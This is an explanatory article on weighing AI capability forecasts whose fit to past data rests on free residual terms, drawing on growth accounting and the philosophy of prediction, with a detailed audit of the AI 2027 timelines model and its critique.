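# How to judge AI capability forecasts that fit past data with free residual terms

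## How a forecast can fit the past without being tested

A capability trend forecast estimates how able AI systems will be at a future date by extending a curve drawn through the measured performance of past systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation survey that language models drafted and researchers revised, reports that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking a forecaster's record and independent validation of its most influential models. Without a track record, the most readily available evidence is in-sample fit, which is how closely the curve matches the data used to build it. A forecast can have an excellent in-sample fit even if no observation could have contradicted it.

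### Two measures of capability

Many of these forecasts use one of two measures. One is the time horizon, published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs the model on the same tasks. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the model works for two hours. Horizons have grown exponentially, so forecasters usually describe the trend by its doubling time,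 the time a horizon takes to double.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines statistically from many benchmarks, deals with a different problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and new models soon find any given one too easy, so no single benchmark covers a long stretch of years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

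score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the formula gives 83% for a capability of 1.60, their estimate for the original GPT-4, and 93% for 2.65, their estimate for GPT-5. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

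That is some 250 fitted numbers, and two things about them no quantity of data could settle. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves each predicted score as it was. So does doubling all of them and halving the slopes. A parameter is identifiable when the data can settle its value, because different values would give visibly different data, and the zero point and the unit of this scale are not identifiable. Ho and colleagues simply pin one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. Nothing is lost, since only the units were in question. (The published index uses a rescaled version.)

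This fit uses neither dates nor computing power, so the pattern over time is a real finding. Among models that were the best when released, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. This extrapolation is a complete forecast, and Ho and colleagues call it naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

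Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating a combined capability score to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models for the fit and the rest for validation. They reported an R² of 0.85, where R² is the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for and 1 is a perfect fit. When they replaced the combined score with scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, R² rose to 0.97. They did not conclude that FrontierMath is the better predictor. Only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a line can fit so few points fairly easily, just as it can fit any two points perfectly.

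### A sum that always comes out right

Suppose that an index like the ECI rose 15 points a year over the past three years, and that a forecaster wants to explain the rise before extending it. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is a measured input, meaning that it can be observed independently of the capability being forecast. The forecaster credits growing compute with 9 points a year and labels the remaining 6 points "algorithmic progress". Because the second term is whatever the first leaves over, the forecast reproduces the past exactly.

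The 6 is a residual term, the part of a forecast set to whatever value closes the gap between the measured inputs and the observed data. It belongs to the wider class of free parameters, which takes in any number that the forecaster chose or fitted with the data in view and that outside evidence does not fix. (The 9 may well be free too. Compute is measured, but the number of index points that a given amount of compute buys is a separate matter.) Here is how the sum would have gone had the index behaved differently:

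| Rise in the index, points a year | Credited to compute | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| 11 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | −5 | 4 |

In the bottom row, the forecaster would need another name for the leftover, perhaps "exhaustion of good training data". The sum would still match, as it does in every row, so the match is no evidence that algorithms add 6 points a year or that compute adds 9.

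The arithmetic guarantees only that the forecast matches the total rise. If the forecaster holds the residual at 6 in every year, the forecast also implies a steady climb. The data could have contradicted this, since the index could have risen by 5, then 10, then 30, which also averages 15, but it rose steadily. This is evidence for a straight-line trend but not for the split between compute and algorithms, because a straight line can be fitted without one.

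The split between compute and algorithms matters when the forecaster looks ahead. If compute growth halves, the forecast above gives 4.5 + 6 = 10.5 points a year. A rival forecast that credited compute with 3 points and algorithms with 12 would give 1.5 + 12 = 13.5. Both fit the past perfectly, but after ten years they differ by 30 points because they assume different splits, and the past rise of the index can't be used to determine which split is right.

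### The residual in economics

Economists met this arithmetic seventy years ago. In growth accounting, the economist takes the growth of a country's output, subtracts the growth of capital and the growth of labour, each weighted by its share of national income, and assigns what remains to productivity:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

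The remainder is named after Robert Solow, who set out the method in 1957. Economists already knew it was large. *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870* (Abramovitz 1956) found that net national product per head roughly quadrupled between the decades 1869–78 and 1944–53. Capital per head tripled, but hours worked per head fell slightly, and the weighted index of all inputs per head rose only 14%. Productivity had to have risen by about 250% to account for the rest. Abramovitz called this result "some sort of measure of our ignorance" because economists knew little about what causes productivity to rise.

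Abramovitz then tested how much the residual depended on an arbitrary choice, which AI forecasters could also do. When he used the 1870s instead of the 1920s as the base period for the weights, the rise in inputs per head was 44%, and the productivity increase fell to 175%. He thought this overstated the effect because he had not also revalued output in the older prices. He also listed factors that his input measures left out: schooling, health, research spending and the changing ages of the workforce. The residual included any contribution from these factors, along with any gains from economies of scale.

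Naming a residual can make it look better understood than it is. Griliches (1998), in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, recalled that early productivity researchers were embarrassed by their large residuals but still attributed them to technical change and other sources of improved efficiency. In the 1970s, the economist Anwar Shaikh argued that Solow's production function fit well because of algebra. Output equals wages plus profits by definition, so if their shares stay steady, a standard production function will fit nearly any data once they are adjusted for the residual. Shaikh demonstrated this with invented data whose points spelled out the word HUMBUG, and the fit was very good. Solow rejected the criticism.

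### Forms of the free term

In AI forecasts the leftover need not be a quantity that one adds at the end. It takes at least five forms.

- An unexplained growth factor multiplies a measured input, as when forecasters multiply physical training compute by accumulated algorithmic progress (the yearly factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls) and call the product effective compute.
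- A curvature parameter sets how quickly the growth rate itself changes, and it can turn exponential growth into superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.
- A break date divides the series in two and lets the line run steeper, or flatter, after it.
- A gap between benchmark and real work puts a delay or a discount between the day a model passes a test and the day it can do the job that the test stands for.
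- A correction to the scores alters the data themselves, for example to allow for faulty questions or for models that met the answers in training.

The growth factor is the term most clearly derived from Solow's residual. In a newsletter post on software progress, Epoch AI describes how researchers collect the training compute, capability and release date of many models, then infer the rate of progress from them. The estimates range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Epoch AI also calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, since much of the gain may come from better data.

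A forecaster can improve the fit by adding curvature or break dates, which bend the curve towards the data points, usually the most recent few, or by correcting the scores so that they lie closer to the curve. The forecaster can also change the assumed gap between benchmark and real work from six months to six years, which shifts the forecast by the same amount without changing the fit to past benchmark scores. All of these terms can be legitimate, since trends do bend and benchmarks do contain faulty questions. But when a forecaster can use them to reach or keep a match with past data, the match is weak evidence that the forecast is right.

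### Why predicted data usually count for more

Philosophers of science say that a theory accommodates data when its author built it to fit them, and predicts data when its author did not use them. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the debate over whether prediction deserves more credit than accommodation back to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar".

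A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why Whewell's side is appealing. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person's prediction for the hundredth toss but not the first person's, although their lists are identical. The chance of getting 99 tosses right by luck is one in 2^99, so the second person very probably has a method that works. Marc Lange's variation weakens the effect. If the 99 tosses had alternated between tails and heads, both people could easily see the pattern, and it would hardly matter who had seen the tosses before listing them.

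Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give an explanation that carries over directly to trend forecasts. Real data are noisy, so a good theory should miss most points by a little. A curve that fits more closely than a good theory would has overfitted: it has followed the noise, and the noise will be different next year. To weigh fit against freedom, they draw on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed that one can estimate how well a family of curves will predict new data as

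log Pr(data | best-fitting curve in the family) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Take invented figures. The best straight line through a series of horizons has a log-likelihood of −20 and two parameters, an intercept and a slope, so it scores −22. Adding a curvature parameter brings the curve nearer to the points and lifts the log-likelihood to −19.5, but k is now 3 and the score drops to −22.5. The bent curve fits the past better, and one should expect it to predict worse. An extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to earn its place.

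Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie, who end up with the same data. Penny built her theory on the first part of the data and then predicted the rest accurately, while Annie had all the data before she began. If we know both theories and can compute Akaike's score for each, we should compare them by those scores, and knowing how the theories were produced adds nothing. If we know neither the theories nor how the two scientists arrived at them, Penny's successful predictions give us a reason to think she did not overfit, and we have no such reason in Annie's case. On their view, accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already in hand, is a defective method only when nothing in it guards against overfitting.

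Readers can usually see an AI forecast's formula, but its parameter count, k, includes only the parameters the forecaster wrote down. If a forecaster tried eight break dates by eye and published the ninth, the formula doesn't show that the other eight were tried. The encyclopedia entry describes a psychology study that compared so many features of infant training with so many later traits that some high correlations were likely to turn up by chance. An out-of-sample test helps protect against this by comparing a forecast with data that played no part in building it, because hidden choices cannot be fitted to noise that has not happened yet. A backtest imitates such a test on past data. The forecaster fits the formula to data up to a cutoff date, predicts what came after, and checks whether the predictions beat a baseline forecast made with a simple rule, such as continuing the last growth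 rate.

Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already known, has an advantage over prediction, because the data are less likely to have been manipulated to suit the theory. This argument has some force when a company forecasts scores that it can also work to raise.

### When the difference vanishes

Data can support a hypothesis that was built to fit them. Colin Howson gives an example, which *Prediction versus Accommodation* reproduces, of an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws a large number of tickets, replacing each one, and proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it comes straight from them. Deborah Mayo explains why such cases differ from fudging. "The fit was assured no matter what" can mean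 no matter what the data were, or no matter whether the hypothesis was true, and only the second is damaging. A false estimate of the urn's contents would probably not have matched the draws. In the toy forecast, by contrast, 9 and 6 would have added up to 15 even if algorithms had contributed nothing and the 6 points had come from companies tuning their models to the tests.

Unlike the index, the urn has a model that nobody doubts. One unknown proportion governs the draws, and the data are needed only to estimate it. John Worrall's general rule is that data used to fix a free parameter support the completed theory only if something else already supports its core. His example is the wave theory of light. A physicist can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bands of light and dark it makes after passing through two slits, but cannot then also count those bands as evidence that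 light is a wave. If the same wavelength gives the right pattern in a different experiment, with one slit, that result supports the wavelength and the wave theory together.

When other evidence has fixed the fitted term, a match with past data supports a forecast as much as a successful prediction would, even if the forecaster already knew the data. This is because the match could have failed. Suppose laboratory experiments, run without reference to the index, found that algorithms contribute 6 points a year, and other experiments found that compute contributes 9. The total matches the index's known rise of 15 points a year. If the experiments had found 2 points for algorithms instead of 6, the total of 11 would not have matched.

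## Writing the forecast out and sorting its inputs

Whether a match with past data supports a forecast depends on how each of its inputs was set. The first step is therefore to write the forecast as equations and list every input with its value, source, date and one of four statuses. An input is *measured* if somebody observed it directly, and *estimated elsewhere* if other researchers derived it from other data. It is *fitted* if the forecaster took the value that best matches the series to be forecast, and *judged* if the forecaster chose it by weighing arguments or by intuition. Fitted and judged inputs are free parameters. If the forecaster has released code, the reader should also check that it matches the written description, because the code produced the published dates.

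AI 2027 is a good forecast to practise on because it has public code, a hostile outside review and a detailed reply. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far outstrip humans. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the model behind the story's early dates. A pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal, examined the model's equations and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and the group replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

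The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company does. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times faster than that engineer. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic built two models of its arrival and ran each thousands of times, drawing new values for the uncertain inputs from a range each time.

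### The time-horizon extension model

The simpler model extends METR's series until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. It uses the 80% horizon, which is roughly a fifth as long as the usual 50% horizon. The number of doublings needed is

n = log₂(required horizon ÷ starting horizon)

The starting horizon is 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. For the required horizon, Lifland chose 10 years and Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, both in working time at 2,000 hours a year. Lifland's required horizon is therefore 80,000 times the starting horizon, or 16.3 doublings, and Jurkovic's is about 1,000 times, or 10 doublings.

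Lifland's 10-year threshold already includes one of the free terms described earlier, the gap between benchmark and real work. He thought a system that can do six-month tasks in a real job could probably automate large coding projects. He then multiplied the six months by 20, mainly because METR's tasks give cleaner feedback than real work and because the people METR timed were neither top experts nor familiar with the code. That adjustment alone adds 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. His 80% range for the threshold runs from one month to 1,200 years.

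The 4.5 months is a compromise. METR's series had doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025 and about every 3.5 months since 2024, though on few data points, and scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, implied 2.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic weighed these up and gave a range of 2.5 to 9 months. They also had to choose a shape for the curve:

- With exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Lifland gave this a probability of 45% and Jurkovic 50%.
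- With superexponential growth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave this 45% and Jurkovic 40%.
- With subexponential growth, each doubling takes 10% more time. Both gave this 10%.

The model adds about 4 months to the time needed for the doublings, to allow for making the system fast and cheap enough. It then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up AI research, and subtracts 1.2 months because companies have better models in-house than they have released.

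The start date is an input too, and an easy one to miss. The simulation begins at publication in April 2025 with a horizon that a model released in February had already reached. The AI Futures Project shows how much this can matter with GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and which had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Counting from Claude's release on 24 February gives a doubling time of about 7 months, close to the long-run trend. Counting from 1 April gives about 5. (The group's own figure is 4, but it takes the interval to be 3.2 months when those dates are 4.2 months apart.)

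### Why the superexponential option dominates

Call the time for the first doubling T, and let each later doubling take a fraction d less time than the one before. The doublings then take T, T(1 − d), T(1 − d)², and so on, and the time for n of them is the sum of a geometric series:

time for n doublings = T × [1 − (1 − d)ⁿ] ÷ d

As n grows, (1 − d)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/d without passing it. With T at 4.5 months and d at 10%, the limit is 45 months, so every doubling, from 15 minutes to a million years and beyond, falls between April 2025 and January 2029. The formula has no sensible answer for later dates. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

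Superexponential growth makes the required horizon matter much less. Under exponential growth, reaching Lifland's threshold takes 73 months and reaching Jurkovic's takes 45, so their eightyfold disagreement about the horizon shifts the forecast by more than two years. Under superexponential growth, the thresholds take 37 and 29 months, and the same disagreement shifts it by less than eight months.

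The starting horizon hardly matters either. According to titotal, a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and reran the simulation. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035 because the simulation also includes the other shapes. The change adds about 36 doublings, which take more than 13 years under exponential growth but less than eight months under superexponential growth with Lifland's threshold.

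The AI Futures Project replied that this is the wrong experiment. It argues that the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the system already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling to match, which shifts the whole curve to the right. Extending the 10% curve backwards by this rule gives a doubling time of about 16 years at a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, with the endpoint more than 160 years away. This answers the objection about nanosecond horizons, but the endpoint still depends only on T and d. The table gives the limit T/d in months, with T at the centre and at both ends of its published range.

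| First doubling | d = 5% | d = 10% | d = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 50 | 25 | 17 |
| 4.5 months | 90 | 45 | 30 |
| 9 months | 180 | 90 | 60 |

The original simulation drew T from a range but fixed d at 10% in every superexponential run, and Lifland and Jurkovic gave no source for the 10%. Lifland added a range for d in a May 2025 update.

The AI Futures Project did give reasons for expecting some acceleration. One was the faster trend in METR's data since 2024, which titotal thought could equally be a temporary bump or a new, faster exponential. The group agreed that the speed-up was not strong evidence. Another reason was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that if older models sat unreleased for longer, true progress has been slower than the release dates suggest, and the group withdrew the argument.

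Two conceptual arguments remain. The first is that planning, splitting up a task and noticing mistakes matter more as tasks get longer, and these skills carry over from one long task to another, so going from one month to two should be easier than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this for language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. The second is that an AI better than people at every length of task would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth can't reach in finite time. titotal found an infinite horizon absurd, since it seems to involve a task that would take a person forever. The group answered that the horizon is relative to people, so an AI only has to succeed at whatever people can do, however long it takes them.

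If one accepts the infinite horizon, growth must become superexponential at some point, but the argument doesn't show that this had happened by a horizon of 15 minutes, and it doesn't support the 10% figure. The AI Futures Project concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end, though it thinks this unlikely and now says it should have given the superexponential option more than 45%. Lifland later tried to estimate d from his own experience of coding, without first working out what his answers would imply. He got about 7% from comparing hours with weeks and about 30% from comparing weeks with years. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the limit is 64 months at 7% and 15 months at 30%.

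### The intermediate speed-ups

The calculation so far is in months of progress at the pace of 2024. The model turns these into calendar months by assuming that AI tools speed up algorithmic research more and more as the superhuman coder gets closer. In the published code, the speed-up followed

V = m₀ × (m₁ ÷ m₀)^(p/P)

where P is the total progress needed, p is the progress so far, m₀ is the speed-up at the start (1.1, meaning 10% faster) and m₁ is the speed-up when the superhuman coder arrives (8.5 for Lifland, 5.5 for Jurkovic). Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, which AI tools don't accelerate, so the overall pace is (V + 1)/2. The code moves forward a day at a time, adding that day's progress, until p reaches P.

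The "exponential" option also includes this step, so its horizon grows faster than exponentially in calendar time. titotal called the label misleading, and the authors added a qualifier. The full calculation below uses Lifland's central values and leaves out a slowdown that the model applies from 2029.

| Step | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Months for the doublings, at the 2024 pace | 73 | 37 |
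| With 4 months for cost and speed | 77 | 41 |
| Calendar months after the speed-ups | 40 | 21 |
| Less the 1.2-month internal lead | 39 | 20 |
| Arrival, counting from April 2025 | mid-2028 | end of 2026 |

The speed-ups remove nearly half of the remaining time in both columns, and they rest on m₀ and m₁, which nobody had measured. (The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to this model, puts full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later, in significant part because it assumes weaker speed-ups.)

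titotal tested the formula by running it backwards. If p can be positive it can also be negative, and the curve ought to give sensible values for the years before 2025. It gave speed-ups below 1 for 2022, as though AI tools had been slowing researchers down, and it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster.

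The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the code to interpolate the excess over 1, so that a 10% speed-up would grow to 20%, then 40%, and could never turn negative. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the intended speed-up is 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. The code interpolated the multipliers themselves and got √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. For a run that needs 60 months of progress, roughly the model's median, the published formula gives 31 calendar months and the intended one gives 39. When the AI Futures Project fixed the bug and reran the full simulation, the median arrival date moved 9 months later. The group also compared the corrected curve with the past and found reasonable agreement, but no measurements of the speed-up existed, so it used the average of guesses by six people in its own circle.

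### The fit to METR's history

Using Jurkovic's central values, titotal compared the same backward run with METR's data and found that the superexponential curve missed the historical horizons badly, while the exponential curve came closer but did not fit well. The AI Futures Project repeated the comparison with Lifland's values and got the same result. After the bug fix, the superexponential curve became the closer fit. It passed close to the past data, while the exponential curve did worse on the three earliest models and better from 2024 onwards.

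The group attributed much of the new fit to luck, since it had never run the model backwards before publishing, and said that doing so would have revealed the bug. It also argued that one noisy series, combined from three sets of tasks, should not weigh heavily against a forecast, and it gave little weight to models before GPT-3.5. That seems fair, but a good fit to the same data should then not weigh heavily in a forecast's favor either. The match is still some evidence for the corrected superexponential curve, because nobody tuned the curve to the early data. It has no bearing on the 10-year threshold or the speed-up of 8.5, because no superhuman coder has existed yet.

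### The benchmarks-and-gaps model

Lifland put more weight on the second model. It starts from the date when an AI system will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks in machine learning. Lifland and Jurkovic took that score to be about the level of the best human. The horizon then grows from a few hours until the system can do well-specified projects that take a person a few weeks. Six further gaps follow, each with its own milestone and an estimated crossing time in months at the 2024 pace. The speed-ups shorten the total, as before. The table gives the central estimates, including those of forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

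| Gap (months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time horizon | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

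The median of the total is somewhat higher than the sum of the medians because the ranges have long upper tails. FutureSearch used the same milestones as Jurkovic but estimated a total more than twice his, which suggests that the evidence constrains these numbers only loosely.

Lifland's estimate of 6 months for the third gap shows how such an input is produced. He guessed that removing repeated scored attempts on RE-Bench would set systems back 1 to 18 months, that this should be multiplied by 2 to 10 because it was only part of the difficulty, and that earlier milestones would leave 10 to 50% of the work to do. He asked o3-mini, an OpenAI language model, to combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and wrote that "this seems roughly right so I'll go with that". If the three ranges are independent and have the same lognormal shape as the model's other inputs, the product is 0.7 to 27 months,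 with a median of about 4. An error of 2 months hardly matters in a range that wide, but a reader who saw only "6 [0.8, 45]" in a summary table could easily mistake it for a measurement.

The row for anything else addresses a common complaint. A participant in the online discussion *Comments on AI 2027* objected that forecasts of this kind have a poor record because people discover new gaps once they have closed the known ones. Another replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what superhuman coding needs. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for undiscovered gaps and FutureSearch allowed 14.7, and it is hard to see what evidence could decide between these estimates in advance.

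### Where the description and the code differed

To estimate when AI would reach the RE-Bench milestone, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far, and it reached 1.5 during 2026. titotal could not find this fit in the code, which takes the date from a range each forecaster entered: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal at first accused Lifland and Jurkovic of leaving this input out of the write-up, then found it there in a table and apologised, but still thought most readers would assume that the simulation used the curve.

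The AI Futures Project replied that the fit had informed the ranges, that the two forecasters' ranges obviously differed, and that the write-up gave a reason for departing from the curve. No new record scores had appeared in the first quarter of 2025, so the curve probably predicted progress slightly too fast. That would justify a later date, but Jurkovic's range is earlier than the curve's. In the input table, this input is classed as "judged", even if a graph appears beside it.

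The curve's ceiling, the highest score any system could reach, was a free term. The forecasters assumed 2.0, tried values from about 1.75 to 2.25, and said the change made little difference. titotal pointed out that all of these values lie above the 1.5 target, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 the target is never reached. When he fitted the ceiling to the data, the curve put RE-Bench scores almost at their maximum already, which he did not believe either. The forecasters defended their guess, which drew on METR's estimates of the best possible scores, and added to the text that the claim held only "within this range". When a forecaster reports that an input hardly matters, the reader should check what range of values was tested.

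The best-known graph of the forecast had a similar problem. It appeared on the AI 2027 website, and members of the group also shared it on social media. It showed METR's data with a steeply rising curve and a caption saying that each doubling gets 15% easier, though the model used 10%. The curve did not come from the model, and Lifland told titotal that he had meant it to give only a rough sense of the forecast. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. The AI Futures Project later found that the curve didn't match its caption either, because a coding error had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier.

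The group apologised for the error but thought titotal was overstating its importance. Members had cited new METR results as weak support for the forecast because the results landed near this curve. The model's central run predicted lower horizons for 2025 than the curve did, so the group argued that comparing the results with that run would have favoured short timelines more strongly. That may be right, but anyone who judged the model by how well the points fit the curve was relying on a curve that differed from the model's central run.

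### What the corrections did to the date

With Lifland's inputs, the original time-horizon model gave a median arrival date of August 2027. His May 2025 update, which he credits mainly to another critic, Peter Johnson, moved it to February 2029. A better treatment of diminishing returns in software research added 13 months, the largest single change. Fixing the interpolation bug moved the median again, to November 2029. The AI Futures Project says that these corrections together lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

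The group called this a substantial change, but a normal one for a young field, and noted that 30% is still a lot. The median moved 27 months because people read the equations and the code closely, not because of new data about AI systems. A reader who skips this step may miss an error just as large.

### Six stories from one series

titotal ended by drawing six curves through METR's data, each with a plausible argument for its shape and for which points to ignore. The dates are when each curve reaches the two forecasters' required horizons.

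| Story | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, and the earliest models don't count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast trend since 2024 is the new normal | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth has been speeding up gently all along | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
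| Progress levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The AI Futures Project did not object to the passage and said it would have fit on its own blog. titotal thinks the data are too thin to support a model with this many parameters, while the group sees them as a reason to rely more on conceptual arguments. Either way, the choice of shape can move the forecast date by a decade or more, so it belongs in the table with its status, like any other input.

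### A count with an unmeasured term

AI 2027 at least gave each of its judgments a number. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of 2024, *Situational Awareness*' chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, reached a similar date with a shorter sum. He counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

progress = compute (0.5 a year) + algorithmic efficiency (0.5 a year) + "unhobbling"

The first rate comes from Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The second, for algorithmic progress, comes from research on image recognition between 2012 and 2021 and, with wider error bars, from Epoch AI's work on language models. Its status is therefore "estimated elsewhere", although algorithmic progress is usually a residual in those studies too. "Unhobbling" is Aschenbrenner's word for removing obvious handicaps, for instance by giving a chatbot tools or letting it reason step by step. He listed it with the other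 two as a driver of progress, but he gave it no yearly rate and left it out of his graph of the total.

At half an order of magnitude a year each, compute and algorithms add up to four orders of magnitude over four years, or a factor of 10,000. Aschenbrenner's headline figure was about 100,000, which requires a value from the upper part of his range for at least one of them. His conclusion depends most on the third term, unhobbling. He expected compute and algorithms to produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and unhobbling to turn the resulting chatbot into something like a remote worker. If the remote worker came early or late, a change in unhobbling could account for it without changing either measured trend.

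### The input table

The table below lists the inputs of the original AI 2027 model, with Lifland's values unless otherwise noted. The same columns can be used for another forecast, with a row for every number, including those the forecaster fixed without comment. If someone adjusted an estimate by hand, the table should show both the original estimate and the adjustment. In the time-horizon model, nine of the twelve rows are based only on judgment.

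| Input | Value (80% range) | Source and date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time-horizon extension** | | | |
| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes (no range) | METR's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | Measured, in the series to be forecast |
| Start date | April 2025 (no range) | Date of publication | Judged |
| Required horizon | 10 work-years (1 month to 1,200 years); Jurkovic: 1.5 months (16 to 4,000 hours) | Forecasters' reasoning, 2025 | Judged |
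| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | METR's trends for 2019–2025 and since 2024, and SWE-bench Verified | Fitted, then adjusted by judgment |
| Probability of exponential, superexponential and subexponential growth | 45%, 45%, 10%; Jurkovic: 50%, 40%, 10% | Conceptual arguments and the recent METR trend | Judged |
| Change in each successive doubling time | 10% (no range until May 2025) | None given | Judged |
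| Time to reach the required cost and speed | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Price trends from Epoch AI and RE-Bench, roughly halved | Estimated elsewhere, then adjusted by judgment |
| Research speed-up at the start | 1.1 (1.03 to 1.3) | Jurkovic's estimate, 2025 | Judged |
| Research speed-up at the superhuman coder | 8.5 (2.5 to 40); Jurkovic: 5.5 (2 to 20) | The group's own takeoff forecast, 2025 | Judged |
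| Share of progress due to algorithms | 50% (no range until May 2025) | Assumption | Judged |
| Slower growth of compute and research staff | Half the pace from about 2028–2029 | Assumption about investment and hiring | Judged |
| Lead of internal over public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Forecasters' estimate, 2025 | Judged |
| **Added by benchmarks-and-gaps** | | | |
| Date of a 1.5 score on RE-Bench | September 2025 to January 2031; Jurkovic: August 2025 to November 2026 | Forecasters, with an S-shaped fit in view | Judged |
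| 80% horizon at that date | 0.5 to 15 hours | Guess at reliability, converted with METR's ratio | Judged |
| Doubling time at that date | 0.5 to 18 months | METR's trends, adjusted "intuitively" | Judged |
| Horizon needed before the other gaps | 8 to 1,000 hours | Forecasters' sense of difficult coding projects | Judged |
| Six further gaps | 24.5 months in all, adding the medians | Price trends for cost and speed; mostly intuition for the rest | Judged, apart from the price trends |

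## Checking whether the data can settle the free terms

The values set by judgment in AI 2027's input table would matter less if past data could correct them. To test this, a reader can change one free term, refit the others, and check whether the fit to past data gets worse. If the fit barely changes, the term is not identifiable from that data, and its value has to come from elsewhere.

### Compute and the calendar

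Take a simple forecast built on effective compute. Physical compute grows by c a year and the residual by a, both counted in powers of ten, so that tenfold growth is 1. Each tenfold gain in effective compute adds b points to an index:

yearly progress = b(c + a)

Forecasters can measure c, but they can infer only the product b(c + a) from the index's history, so any value of a will fit with a suitable b.

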